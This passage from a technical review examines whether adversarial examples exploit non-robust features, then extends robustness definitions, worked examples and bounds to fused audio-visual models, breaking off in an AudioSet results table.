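Goh looked for non-robust features in a case simple enough to check, using linear features to separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. A linear feature multiplies the pixels x by weights a and divides by ‖a‖_Σ, the spread of the result over the data. Its usefulness under attack is then

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ

where ‖a‖* measures how much an attacker can shift the weighted sum per unit of budget. As in the Gaussian model, the attack costs most in directions where the data vary little. Goh examined the main directions of variation in the images one at a time and found none that was both useful and fragile. Fine-grained patterns were more fragile but also less useful. He could build a useful non-robust feature by adding up many weak, fragile ones, much as Tsipras and colleagues had done in their artificial task.

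### Leakage and copying

Another concern was robust feature leakage in the mislabelled datasets. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this with ten linear features from a robust linear classifier. Because the features were linear, he could prove they were robust to ℓ2 changes of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on these features alone and tested it on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

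With the random-label dataset, the classifier reached 23.5%, so some robust information had leaked. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% on CIFAR-10 for this dataset, which makes the leak look more important. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might recover more. The fixed-label dataset gives more reliable evidence, because the classifier scored only 6.81% with it, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

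In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) offered a different explanation. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63% accuracy. He then relabelled the training images with this network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered but mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

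Wallace attributes the results to distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about that network. In a more extreme case, he used a handwritten-digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these mislabelled pictures then recognised 91% of real digits. On this view, the perturbations in the original experiments are one of several ways to pass on what a network has learned.

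Engstrom and colleagues replied that their own account describes this copying of features from one network to another. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network that learns this association will do better than chance on real frogs, because the association is partly true. They also cited Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels agree with the attacked network's predictions just as well as those in the PGD dataset do. Training on it passed on almost none of that network's accuracy. So agreement with a trained network is not enough to pass on accuracy, and the images must also contain something that other networks can use on real photographs.

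### The same features under four kinds of training

All these experiments trained networks on labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* extends the test to three kinds of training that do not use labels. If someone plants a meaningless pattern in the training images of one class, a classifier will learn to use it, so a pattern can help with classification without capturing anything about the object. The researchers therefore propose that a truly useful feature should help under several learning paradigms (kinds of training objective).

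They treat a feature g as a filter that turns an image into one containing only that feature, and measure its usefulness as follows:

1. Train an encoder on the filtered images under a learning paradigm T.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output, using labels. This step is called linear probing.
3. Measure accuracy on the test set, written U(g, T).
4. Divide by the accuracy that the same paradigm reaches with the original images.
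5. Take the lowest ratio over all the paradigms:

usefulness across paradigms = min over T of [ U(g, T) / U(original images, T) ]

The four paradigms were supervised learning, contrastive learning, masked prediction and diffusion. The contrastive method, SimCLR, trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. The masked-prediction method trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image, and the diffusion method trains it to remove added noise. To get the features, the researchers rebuilt the robust dataset and its control. The control, which they call the non-robust dataset, contains the features of an ordinary supervised network.

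On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307. These scores are ratios to the accuracy reached with the original images, so if a paradigm reached 80% with those images, a score of 0.307 would mean about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In the original supervised experiment, networks trained on the two datasets had been about equally accurate. The robust features also did much better on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, where they scored 0.672 and the non-robust features scored well under 0.2.

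The researchers also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels. This table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy for each combination when they built the images from random noise:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked prediction | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked prediction | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
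| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Features did best under the paradigm they came from. The gap was clear for features from contrastive learning but not for those from masked prediction, which were weak under every paradigm and did almost as well under contrastive learning as under masked prediction.

Adversarial examples showed a similar division, transferring well between supervised networks with three different architectures but poorly between networks trained under different paradigms, even when the architecture was the same. On the features account, this means networks trained with different objectives rely on different non-robust features.

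The researchers acknowledge that the division is not absolute. Without an attack, classification accuracy was 78.51%. Attacking the full contrastive loss reduced it to 70.31%, and removing the image alterations and an extra layer from that attack reduced it further, to 59.76%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the encoder's output away from its output on the clean image, reduced accuracy to 33.20%. Attacking the supervised loss directly reduced it to 0.78%. Some of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from how the researchers set up the attack.

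### Whether an unused feature is unreal

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training paradigm. The low scores could also arise because the other objectives do little to make an encoder keep these features.

The researchers capped the perturbation at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 in the non-robust CIFAR-10 images but set no cap for the robust ones. As a result, a robust image visibly resembles its assigned class, while a non-robust image still looks like the randomly chosen picture it started from, with a faint pattern added. An encoder trained without labels will mostly learn the visible content, which matches the label in the robust dataset but is unrelated to it in the non-robust one.

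A network trained to reconstruct images has little incentive to learn a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label. A pattern with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 has a total squared size of 0.25, spread over 3,072 pixel values, so ignoring it completely would add only about 0.00008 to the network's average squared error. A network trained contrastively may also fail to learn the pattern, because contrastive training rewards outputs that stay the same when a developer crops or recolours the image, and those changes may destroy the pattern.

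The new experiment counts against the idea that the data contain one set of non-robust features that any competent network will learn. It does not refute the weaker claim that photographs contain non-robust features, because Ilyas and colleagues' definition of these features does not mention training objectives. The features a network learns depend on its training objective as well as the data, and fused models vary widely in their objectives.

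Buckner (2020) suggests in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some predictive patterns people cannot perceive may be real properties of objects, while others may be artifacts of deep learning. Buckner compares artifacts to lens flares, which can help with prediction even though they come partly from the camera. A pattern that only one training objective picks up looks more like an artifact. But an attacker can still fool a network that relies on a predictive artifact by reversing the artifact, so the features account of vulnerability does not depend on the pattern being a real property of the object.

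### Measuring how many attacks use features

If both bugs and features exist, the practical question is how common each is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* introduces a measure based on transfer. The researchers trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting parameters and averaged their predictions. For each successful attack, they computed

score = D(clean image, attacked image) / average D between clean images of the two classes

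where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the copies' averaged predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score near 1 means that the copies see as much change as between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the copies see almost no change, so the attack is probably an adversarial bug.

To check the measure, the researchers repeated Nakkiran's experiment. Networks trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule, but those trained on examples made not to transfer reached only 11.3% and 7.8%. The researchers also applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label, compared with only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, 85.7% of which went back to the correct label.

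For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.05 was:

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, about half of the successful attacks were bugs at the smallest budget, and almost none were at 8/255, the usual test budget. However, PGD normally continues after the label has flipped, using the remaining budget to strengthen the network's classification of the image as the target class. An attack at 8/255 may therefore contain useful features even where a much smaller bug would have been enough. The score describes what a perturbation contains but does not identify which part caused the error.

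Sharpness-aware training (the second column) keeps the loss low when the network's parameters change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest ℓ2 change that shifted useful features averaged 0.38 under both kinds of training, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. This result, which the features account alone does not predict, is the paper's best evidence for two separate weaknesses, because sharpness-aware training reduced the bugs but left the features as fragile as before.

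One limitation of the measure is that it treats transfer as evidence of a useful feature. All four copies had the same architecture and training procedure, so a flaw shared by every ResNet-50 trained this way would also count as a feature. The researchers note that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure may not work where training runs vary a lot.

### Why robust datasets give limited robustness

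*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also retested the robust-dataset experiment, this time with AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.93%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it fell to 12.37%. That budget allows changes of up to 0.87 in ℓ2 norm on a CIFAR-10 image, so part of the fall may reflect a larger attack.

Other training objectives gave almost no robustness. With a robust dataset built from a supervised network, the worst of the four paradigms had 0.23% accuracy under perturbations of size 4/255. Ordinary training details also mattered, as random flips and crops raised robust accuracy in the supervised ℓ2 test from 8.24% to 19.49%. The original finding therefore holds roughly as reported for supervised networks under the norm originally used, but not more widely.

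The two papers explain the shortfall differently. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* takes it as evidence that some vulnerability comes from the model and not from the data. If so, the successful attacks on these networks might be mostly bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tested that possibility. Under attacks of size 8/255, a network trained on a robust dataset kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. But only 6.4% of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.05. Most of them changed features that the other copies also used.

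The researchers proposed that the network had learned non-robust features again. When they used the network to build a second robust dataset, the new images looked much more like those in the non-robust dataset than those in the first robust one. A robust feature, such as a detector for an animal's shape, may be made up of many fragile patterns. An ordinary network can learn those patterns from the rebuilt images without learning to combine them robustly. Under this explanation, non-robust features are still a cause of vulnerability, but rebuilding the images in this way is not enough to remove them.

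### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how a network stores features. A layer with n numbers can hold only n completely separate directions. If most features are inactive on any given input, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

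The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs the interference is small and the network can learn to suppress it, but an attacker can make many small interferences add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.1. Each one adds 0.01 to the target feature, so together they add 1. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

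Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on 30 small networks, trained to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

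In real networks they could measure superposition only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. The approximation was more accurate for ResNet-18 networks with more adversarial training, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Since the single-step method also fools many ordinary networks, an attack can probably work without a large rise at the last stage.

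The features account would also predict better approximations for robust networks, because if adversarial training discards non-robust features, fewer features are left to store. The small networks give better evidence that superposition is a separate cause, but they reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot directly change superposition in a real network, and so cannot measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

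If superposition explains attacks, a network with more room for the same features should be more robust, and an attack should activate many features unrelated to the target class. The features account predicts neither. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-dataset result by proposing that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible, since the data could contain fragile features and the network could also store them in a way that makes them easier to attack.

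### Whether robust networks become alike

If the data determined the robust features, networks limited to those features might become similar. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that such networks do become similar, whatever their architecture or starting parameters. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this proposal in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), using networks trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10.

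On ordinary photographs, the networks assigned the same label less often as robustness increased. Robust networks are usually less accurate, which leaves more room for different mistakes, but agreement was also well below the limit set by differences in accuracy. The outputs just before the final layer did become more similar on the full ImageNet set, according to four measures. On the other two datasets, only one of the four rose reliably with robustness.

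Klabunde and colleagues also used the robust dataset's technique to rebuild images so that they contained the features one network relies on. For all three datasets, robust networks gave more similar internal outputs on these images than ordinary networks did. This suggests that robust networks do share more of the features they use. Much of the disagreement about labels seemed to come from the final layer. When the researchers replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same data, the networks agreed more often but lost some accuracy and robustness.

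Two robust networks can use the same features but weight them differently, so the features account does not strictly require robust networks to agree. But the results are evidence against a stronger version of the account, in which the data alone determine what a robust network learns.

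## What robust and non-robust mean when there are several inputs

In every experiment in the last two sections, the attacker had one image to change and one limit on the size of the change. Ilyas and colleagues define robust and non-robust features for any specified set of allowed perturbations, so their definitions cover a fused model if the sound and the video are treated as one long input. But each feature then gets a single label, robust or non-robust. With two inputs, a feature can be robust to changes in the sound but not to changes in the video, so the definitions need a separate perturbation set for each input.

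### A perturbation set for each input

Take an audio input a, a video input v and a label y that is +1 or −1. Δ_A(a) is the set of changes the attacker may make to the audio, and Δ_V(v) is the set for the video. Both include making no change. A feature f(a, v) is a function of the pair, again scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness on clean data is

ρ = E[ y · f(a, v) ]

and it has three values under attack:

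γ_A = E[ inf over δ in Δ_A(a) of y · f(a + δ, v) ]

γ_V = E[ inf over η in Δ_V(v) of y · f(a, v + η) ]

γ_AV = E[ inf over both δ and η of y · f(a + δ, v + η) ]

An attacker with more options can do at least as much damage, so γ_AV is never higher than γ_A or γ_V, and neither of those is higher than ρ. A useful feature is robust to audio attacks if γ_A is above zero and non-robust to them if γ_A is below zero. The same rule applies to video attacks, using γ_V, and to attacks on both inputs, using γ_AV.

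A feature that depends only on the video has γ_A = ρ, however fragile it is, because an attacker who can change only the audio cannot affect it. Calling a fused model's feature "non-robust" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which inputs the attacker can change.

A feature can also survive an attack on either input alone but fail when the attacker changes both. Suppose a feature is the sum of an audio part and a video part, has a usefulness of 0.9, and loses 0.6 of that under either attack. Then γ_A and γ_V are both 0.3, but γ_AV is −0.3.

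Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, define the attacker's options in the same way, by combining every allowed change to one input with every allowed change to the other. They point out that the resulting set is not a ball in one of the usual norms. If an attacker may change each input by an ℓ2 distance of 1, the two changes together can have an ℓ2 size of √2, or about 1.41. A ball of radius 1 around the pair leaves out some of these attacks. A ball of radius 1.41 includes them all, but it also lets the attacker change the audio alone by 1.41.

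It is not always clear which kind of limit a published attack uses. Li and colleagues (2022) give the audio and video perturbations separate limits when they state the attacker's aim, but their update step appears to project the pair onto a single ball. If so, an attacker who changes both inputs has no more total budget than one who changes only the sound.

### Budgets without a common unit

A single ball also measures changes to all inputs on the same scale. It treats a change of 1 in a spectrogram value as equal to a change of 1 in a pixel value, although the first measures sound energy in a frequency band and the second measures brightness. Scaling features to a variance of 1 doesn't help, because it removes the units of the feature but not the units of the input.

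Wang and colleagues count changed elements instead of using norms. They divide each input into basic elements, such as pixels, 3D points or audio frames, and let the attacker modify, add or delete up to r₁ elements of the first input and r₂ of the second. This works for many kinds of data, including recordings whose length the attacker can change. However, it still doesn't establish how changes to one input compare with changes to the other, since one audio frame may matter far more than one pixel. It also doesn't limit how much each element changes, so a person might easily notice an allowed attack.

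Researchers could use human perception as a shared scale, setting each budget at the largest change that most people fail to notice. The two budgets would then be comparable even though their numbers differ. Researchers would have to test people on both inputs together, because a small delay in the sound might be inaudible by itself but obvious when people can see the speaker's lips.

### Text

An attacker cannot change a word by 0.01. Even the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character or word, and a reader can usually see it. For text, "too small to notice" therefore has to become "same meaning", and the perturbation set for a text t becomes

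Δ_T(t) = { t′ : t′ means the same as t to a human reader }

The rest of the definition carries over. Suppose positive reviews use "film" 60% of the time and "movie" 40%, and negative reviews do the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of review, a feature that is +1 for "film" and −1 for "movie" has a usefulness of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An attacker can swap one word for the other in any review without changing its meaning, which lowers the usefulness to −1. The word choice is therefore a useful non-robust feature, even though everyone can see the change.

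The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Deleting "not" changes one word and can reverse the correct label. A model guaranteed to give the same answer after any one-word change would therefore be wrong on some texts.

When a model takes an image as well as text, the allowed changes to the text may depend on the image too. For example, if a model judges whether a caption fits a photograph, replacing "dog" with "poodle" leaves the correct answer unchanged when the photograph shows a poodle, but makes the caption false when it shows a spaniel. In such tasks, the attacker can't choose changes to the text and the image independently.

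### A fused model that inherits a fragile feature

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses the same kind of Gaussian data as the model in the section on the image experiments, with one coordinate for each input. For a label y of +1 or −1:

- the audio reading a has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1;
- the video reading v has mean y and standard deviation 1;
- the two are independent once y is fixed.

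The audio is the better predictor because its means are two standard deviations from zero, while the video's are only one. The best linear classifier weights each reading by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the audio and 1 for the video. Its score is 20a + v, with mean 5y and standard deviation √5 (about 2.24).

Now let an attacker shift a reading by 0.3 against the label. The accuracies are:

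| Attack | Audio alone | Video alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| Audio shifted by 0.3 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 32.7% |
| Video shifted by 0.3 | 97.7% | 75.8% | 98.2% |
| Both shifted by 0.3 | 15.9% | 75.8% | 28.0% |

Without an attack, the fused model does slightly better than a classifier that uses either input alone. Under the audio attack, it does better than the audio classifier but far worse than the video classifier, which doesn't use the audio. The audio feature is useful but non-robust, and the fused model is vulnerable too because ordinary training gives that feature most of the weight.

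The fused score is itself a feature, and its usefulness shows the same pattern. It is 0.91 on clean data, −0.18 under the audio attack, 0.86 under the video attack and −0.24 under both. Goh's formula for a linear feature gives these values once it has a separate penalty for each input:

usefulness under attack = E[ y · f ] − ε_A · ‖w_A‖* / ‖w‖_Σ − ε_V · ‖w_V‖* / ‖w‖_Σ

Here w_A and w_V are the weights on the audio and the video, and ‖w‖_Σ is the spread of the unscaled score over all the data, about 5.48. The audio penalty is 0.3 × 20 / 5.48 = 1.10, and the video penalty is 0.3 × 1 / 5.48 = 0.05. For a linear feature the penalties add, so an attacker can work out the best change to each input separately.

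Both budgets are 0.3, but that is three standard deviations of the audio noise and less than a third of a standard deviation of the video noise. If the developer stores the audio in units ten times smaller, every audio number becomes ten times larger. The best weights are then 2 and 1, and clean accuracy is still 98.7%. A budget of 0.3 now allows only a tenth of the earlier change in the sound, so fused accuracy under the audio attack rises from 32.7% to 97.5%. Comparing inputs under numerically equal budgets can therefore make either one look more fragile, depending on the units.

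The best linear weights change if the developer knows the budgets. An attack of size ε moves a reading's mean towards zero by ε, so the best weight becomes the reduced mean divided by the variance, or zero if the attack pushes the mean past zero. An audio budget of 0.1 in the original units halves the audio weight, from 20 to 10. At 0.2 or more, the best audio weight is zero, so the robust classifier uses only the video.

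The original definitions count a robust useful feature mixed with a fragile useless one as "useful and non-robust". This loophole matters more with two inputs, because fused models routinely mix features from different inputs. Suppose the audio reading is pure noise with standard deviation 0.1, but a badly trained model still uses the score 20a + v. The video gives the score a usefulness of 0.41, and an audio change of 0.3 lowers that to −2.04. The score counts as useful and non-robust to audio attacks, although the audio contains no information about the label. So an attack on one input can succeed even if that input contains no useful feature. On single images, the fixed-label dataset could distinguish such mixtures from features that are both useful and fragile, and a test on a fused model would need something similar.

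### A feature that exists only in the pair

In the first example, the fused score was the sum of an audio part and a video part. A joint feature is one that no such sum can reproduce. For example, a speaker might be sincere when the words and voice are both warm or both cold, and insincere when they don't match. Sincerity would then depend on a joint feature, and neither the words nor the voice alone would reveal it.

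A second illustration reduces this to its simplest form. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and set

y = s₁ · s₂, a = 0.1 · s₁, v = s₂

The audio reading reveals s₁, but y is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The same is true of the video. Every feature computed from one input therefore has zero usefulness, and so does every sum of such features. The product f(a, v) = 10 · a · v always equals y, so its usefulness is 1.

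A simple check shows that the product is a joint feature. For any sum of an audio part and a video part, the quantity

f(a, v) − f(a′, v) − f(a, v′) + f(a′, v′)

is zero for all choices of the four readings, because each part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the product, with a = 0.1, a′ = −0.1, v = 1 and v′ = −1, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

An audio change of 0.2 flips the audio reading between 0.1 and −0.1, so the product always has the wrong sign and its usefulness drops from 1 to −1. A video change of 0.2 can reduce the magnitude of the video reading only from 1 to 0.8, which leaves the usefulness at 0.8. The feature is non-robust to audio attacks and robust to video attacks, although it belongs to neither input alone.

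The attacks on the two inputs also interact. An attacker who changes only the video does the most damage by shrinking its reading. If the attacker has already reversed the audio, shrinking the video reading weakens the wrong answer and gives a usefulness of −0.8. Enlarging the video reading to 1.2 is then a stronger attack, with a usefulness of −1.2. In the linear example, an attacker could compute the two perturbations separately and combine them, but for a joint feature this can give a weaker attack than searching over both at once.

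Applying the single-input definitions to the audio and the video separately classifies every audio feature and every video feature as useless. A researcher who checked each input in turn would therefore find no non-robust features, yet a fused model that had learned the product would be perfectly accurate on clean data and wrong on every example under the audio attack. Applying the original definition to the whole pair finds the product but does not show which input makes it fragile.

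A late-fusion system that adds two scores and thresholds the total can get at most three of the four sign combinations right, or 75%. CLIP and models with early or middle fusion can represent joint features, but experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training on real data leads them to learn fragile joint features.

### A theorem about one clip

In 2022, Li and colleagues challenged a common belief that a model with several inputs must be more robust because those inputs record the same event more than once. Their Theorem 1 states that the dataset contains at least one sample for which an attack on the audio alone, or on the video alone, can break a fused model. The attack must stay within that sample's single-input threshold, which is the smallest change that would alter the output of a classifier using only that input.

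The proof considers a clip whose correct label is −1. The audio branch gives the score −s, which is right, and the video branch gives +t, which is wrong. The fused score is their sum, −s + t.

If t is larger than s, the fused model is wrong even without an attack. Otherwise, consider an attack that raises the audio score from −s to 0, the audio classifier's boundary. If the score changes continuously, it passes through −t/2 on the way. At that point the fused score is −t/2 + t = t/2, which is positive, so the fused model has already changed its answer.

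In the first illustration, take a clip with y = +1 and an audio reading of 0.2, which contributes 4 to the fused score. An attacker can change an audio-only classifier's answer by lowering the reading by 0.2. If the video reading is −1, which is wrong for this clip, the fused score is 3 and lowering the audio reading by 0.15 is enough, so the fused model is easier to break than the audio-only classifier. If the video reading is +1, which is right, the fused score is 5 and the attacker has to lower the audio reading by 0.25, so the fused model is harder to break.

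In that illustration, both inputs point to the correct label on 82% of clips, while the audio is right and the video wrong on 15.5%. The theorem concerns only the second kind, and one such clip is enough to make it true. It gives no estimate of how many a real dataset contains. The proof also assumes that at least one exists, and its first case involves no attack, because the fused model's answer is already wrong.

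Another weakness is that the theorem does not show that an imperceptible change to one input can break a fused model, which is the claim that would matter for security. The single-input threshold varies from clip to clip, and anyone may be able to hear a change that large.

Li and colleagues compare the effect to the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable a listener hears. They suggest that fusion distorts the boundary between classes in unpredictable ways. Their proof does not show this distortion, because it only adds two scores, and a McGurk-like distortion would need a joint feature. The proof also does not specify whether the attacked feature is useful, so it is equally compatible with non-robust features and with quirks of one trained network.

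### A lower bound for late fusion

Other theoretical work concerns how large a perturbation a given fused model can withstand. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a guarantee for models that join the outputs of two encoders and apply a linear classifier. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, extended the guarantee to late fusion.

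In their setting, each input has its own classifier, which gives every class a raw score called a logit. The fused logits are a weighted average, with non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1. The bound uses two more quantities for each input:

- the confidence margin ξ, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the closest competing class;
- the Lipschitz constant τ, which is the most the margin can change when the input moves by an ℓ2 distance of 1.

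Let R be the ℓ2 size of the smallest change to the pair that brings the fused model to a tie between the two classes. Then

R ≥ ( w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ ) / √( (w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)² )

The proof has three steps:

1. On the clean pair the fused margin is w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂, and at a tie it is zero. The attack has to remove all of it.
2. If the attacker moves the first input by d₁ and the second by d₂, the margin can fall by at most w₁τ₁d₁ + w₂τ₂d₂.
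3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²) times √(d₁² + d₂²). The last factor is the size of the whole perturbation, so dividing gives the bound.

For an average positive clip in the first illustration, the margins are 0.2 and 1, and both Lipschitz constants are 1. The weights 20 and 1 give a bound of 5/√401, or 0.25. (Scaling the weights to sum to 1 doesn't change the bound.) Equal weights give 1.2/√2, or 0.85, so the average clip can withstand a change more than three times as large, but clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 88.4%. The fusion weights control the trade-off between using the fragile audio feature and resisting attacks on it.

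Yang and colleagues also consider attacks on a single input. The numerator stays the same, and the denominator becomes w₁τ₁ for the first input or w₂τ₂ for the second. This product, which they call the vulnerability indicator, is 20 for audio and 1 for video in the illustration, so the average clip withstands an audio change of 0.25 or a video change of 5.

They use the indicator to explain why attacks on one input are often much more effective than attacks on another. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips showing actions that people can both see and hear, their ordinary fused model had 64.3% accuracy. A PGD attack on the video reduced this to 61.6%, while one on the sound reduced it to 11.0%. The model also relied more on the sound, since its accuracy was 23.0% without the sound and 48.0% without the video. This fits the idea that the model preferred a fragile input. But both attacks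 used an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, which may be a much larger change for the sound than for the video. On the same dataset, Li and colleagues found instead that the video was the fragile input.

Yang and colleagues then trained models to enlarge the smaller margins and to choose weights that raise the bound. Accuracy under the audio attack rose from 11.0% to 32.7%, and clean accuracy rose to 75.8%. This suggests that the terms in the bound affect robustness. But Croce and Hein found that larger output scores can also weaken PGD without making a model more robust, so a stronger attack might bring accuracy below 32.7%.

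### What the bound assumes

The late-fusion bound applies only to samples that the fused model already classifies correctly, and only when the fused output is a weighted sum of separate scores, so it does not cover joint features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own version, noting that their assumptions exclude a transformer in which both inputs influence every token.

The proof by Gong and colleagues also assumes that the attack does not change the weights. Some late-fusion systems choose new weights for each sample, for example by giving more weight to whichever input looks more reliable. An attacker could increase the wrong branch's weight by making it look confident, and the proof does not cover this case. Gong and colleagues still apply their training method both to these systems and to systems with fixed weights.

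They conclude from the bound that larger confidence margins make a fused system more robust, but this holds only if the Lipschitz constants do not also grow. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes every margin and every Lipschitz constant ten times larger, so the bound does not change. Their training loss rewards larger margins and has no term that limits the Lipschitz constants.

With more than two classes, a safe guarantee requires computing the bound for every wrong class and taking the smallest, because the runner-up on the clean input may not be the class that an attacker can reach with the smallest change.

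The bound also measures the attack with a single ℓ2 radius and so depends on the units of the two inputs. The second step of the proof leads to a version without this problem. If the attacker has a separate budget for each input, ε₁ and ε₂, the answer cannot change as long as

w₁τ₁ε₁ + w₂τ₂ε₂ < w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂

Each Lipschitz constant is a change in margin per unit of its own input, so multiplying it by that input's budget cancels the input's units. In the illustration, budgets of 0.2 for audio and 0.3 for video give 4.3 on the left side of the inequality and 5 on the right, so the average clip is safe. Raising the audio budget to 0.3 increases the left side to 6.3, which is more than 5, and the guarantee no longer holds.

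Gong and colleagues tested their method with random noise and blanked-out text. These experiments do not test the bound, because an attacker looks for the worst direction and random noise rarely hits it. The method raised the accuracy of fixed-weight late fusion on all four datasets in the main comparison. It also reduced the loss of accuracy under the heaviest Gaussian noise on three of them. On the fourth, CREMA-D, a dataset of actors expressing six emotions, that loss grew slightly from 15.65 to 16.45 percentage points, so the gain there came from better accuracy overall.

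### A guarantee that allows joint features

Wang and colleagues' MMCert gives a robustness guarantee that does not depend on how the model combines its inputs. It repeatedly picks a few random elements from each input, runs the model on those elements alone, and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes only a few elements will leave most of these selections unchanged.

Suppose a clip has 100 audio frames and 50 video frames, and each selection contains five of each. If the attacker modifies two audio frames and one video frame, a selection avoids the modified audio with probability 0.902 and the modified video with probability 0.9. It avoids both with probability 0.812. For attacks that modify elements, and ignoring small rounding terms, the answer is certain to stay the same if

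p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2 × (1 − 0.812) = 0.376

where p₁ is a lower limit on the share of selections that give the top answer and p₂ an upper limit on the share for the runner-up. Shares of 70% and 30% would be enough.

The fused model inside this procedure can use any joint feature that remains after the random selection. However, the guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying model may be as fragile as before. The guarantee also covers only attacks that leave most elements unchanged. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every audio frame by an inaudible amount affects every selection, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of perturbation that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

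## Attacks on AudioSet classifiers that combine sound and video

Two Carnegie Mellon University studies, from 2020 and 2022, come closest to applying the features account to fused models. Both attack classifiers that use the sound and video of AudioSet clips. In the 2020 study, Li and colleagues cited Ilyas and colleagues' image experiments as their inspiration. They hoped adversarial perturbations would reveal which features an audio-visual network learns and whether those features are robust, but they did not test the account itself. The 2022 study explains robustness by the shape of each class in the network's internal feature space, without appealing to non-robust features.

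### Labels and networks

AudioSet's labels are weak, meaning they name the sounds in a ten-second clip but not when they occur. *AudioTagging Done Right* (2022) notes that when the dataset's makers checked the labels, their estimates of label quality ranged from 0% to 100%. Some classes have far more clips than others, and the balanced subset has only 22,176 of the roughly two million training clips.

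Nakkiran used black and white images to show that a network can become fragile just by fitting wrong labels. Wrong labels in AudioSet could therefore make a classifier fragile even if it used no non-robust features.

The audio half of the 2020 network passed the spectrogram through ten convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then through two transformer blocks. The video half used a network already trained on IG65M, a separate video collection. Li and colleagues kept the core of that network fixed and trained only the layers after it. Their best fused model had a clean mAP of 0.441, compared with 0.431 for the best earlier model they cite.

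### One audio perturbation, four kinds of fusion

The 2020 attack used the universal audio perturbation described earlier and left the video unchanged. Spread evenly over the spectrogram's 25,600 values, the ℓ2 budget of 0.3 would move each value by about 0.002. The results for the four fused versions were:

| Fusion | Clean mAP | mAP under audio attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.41 | 0.07 | 83% |
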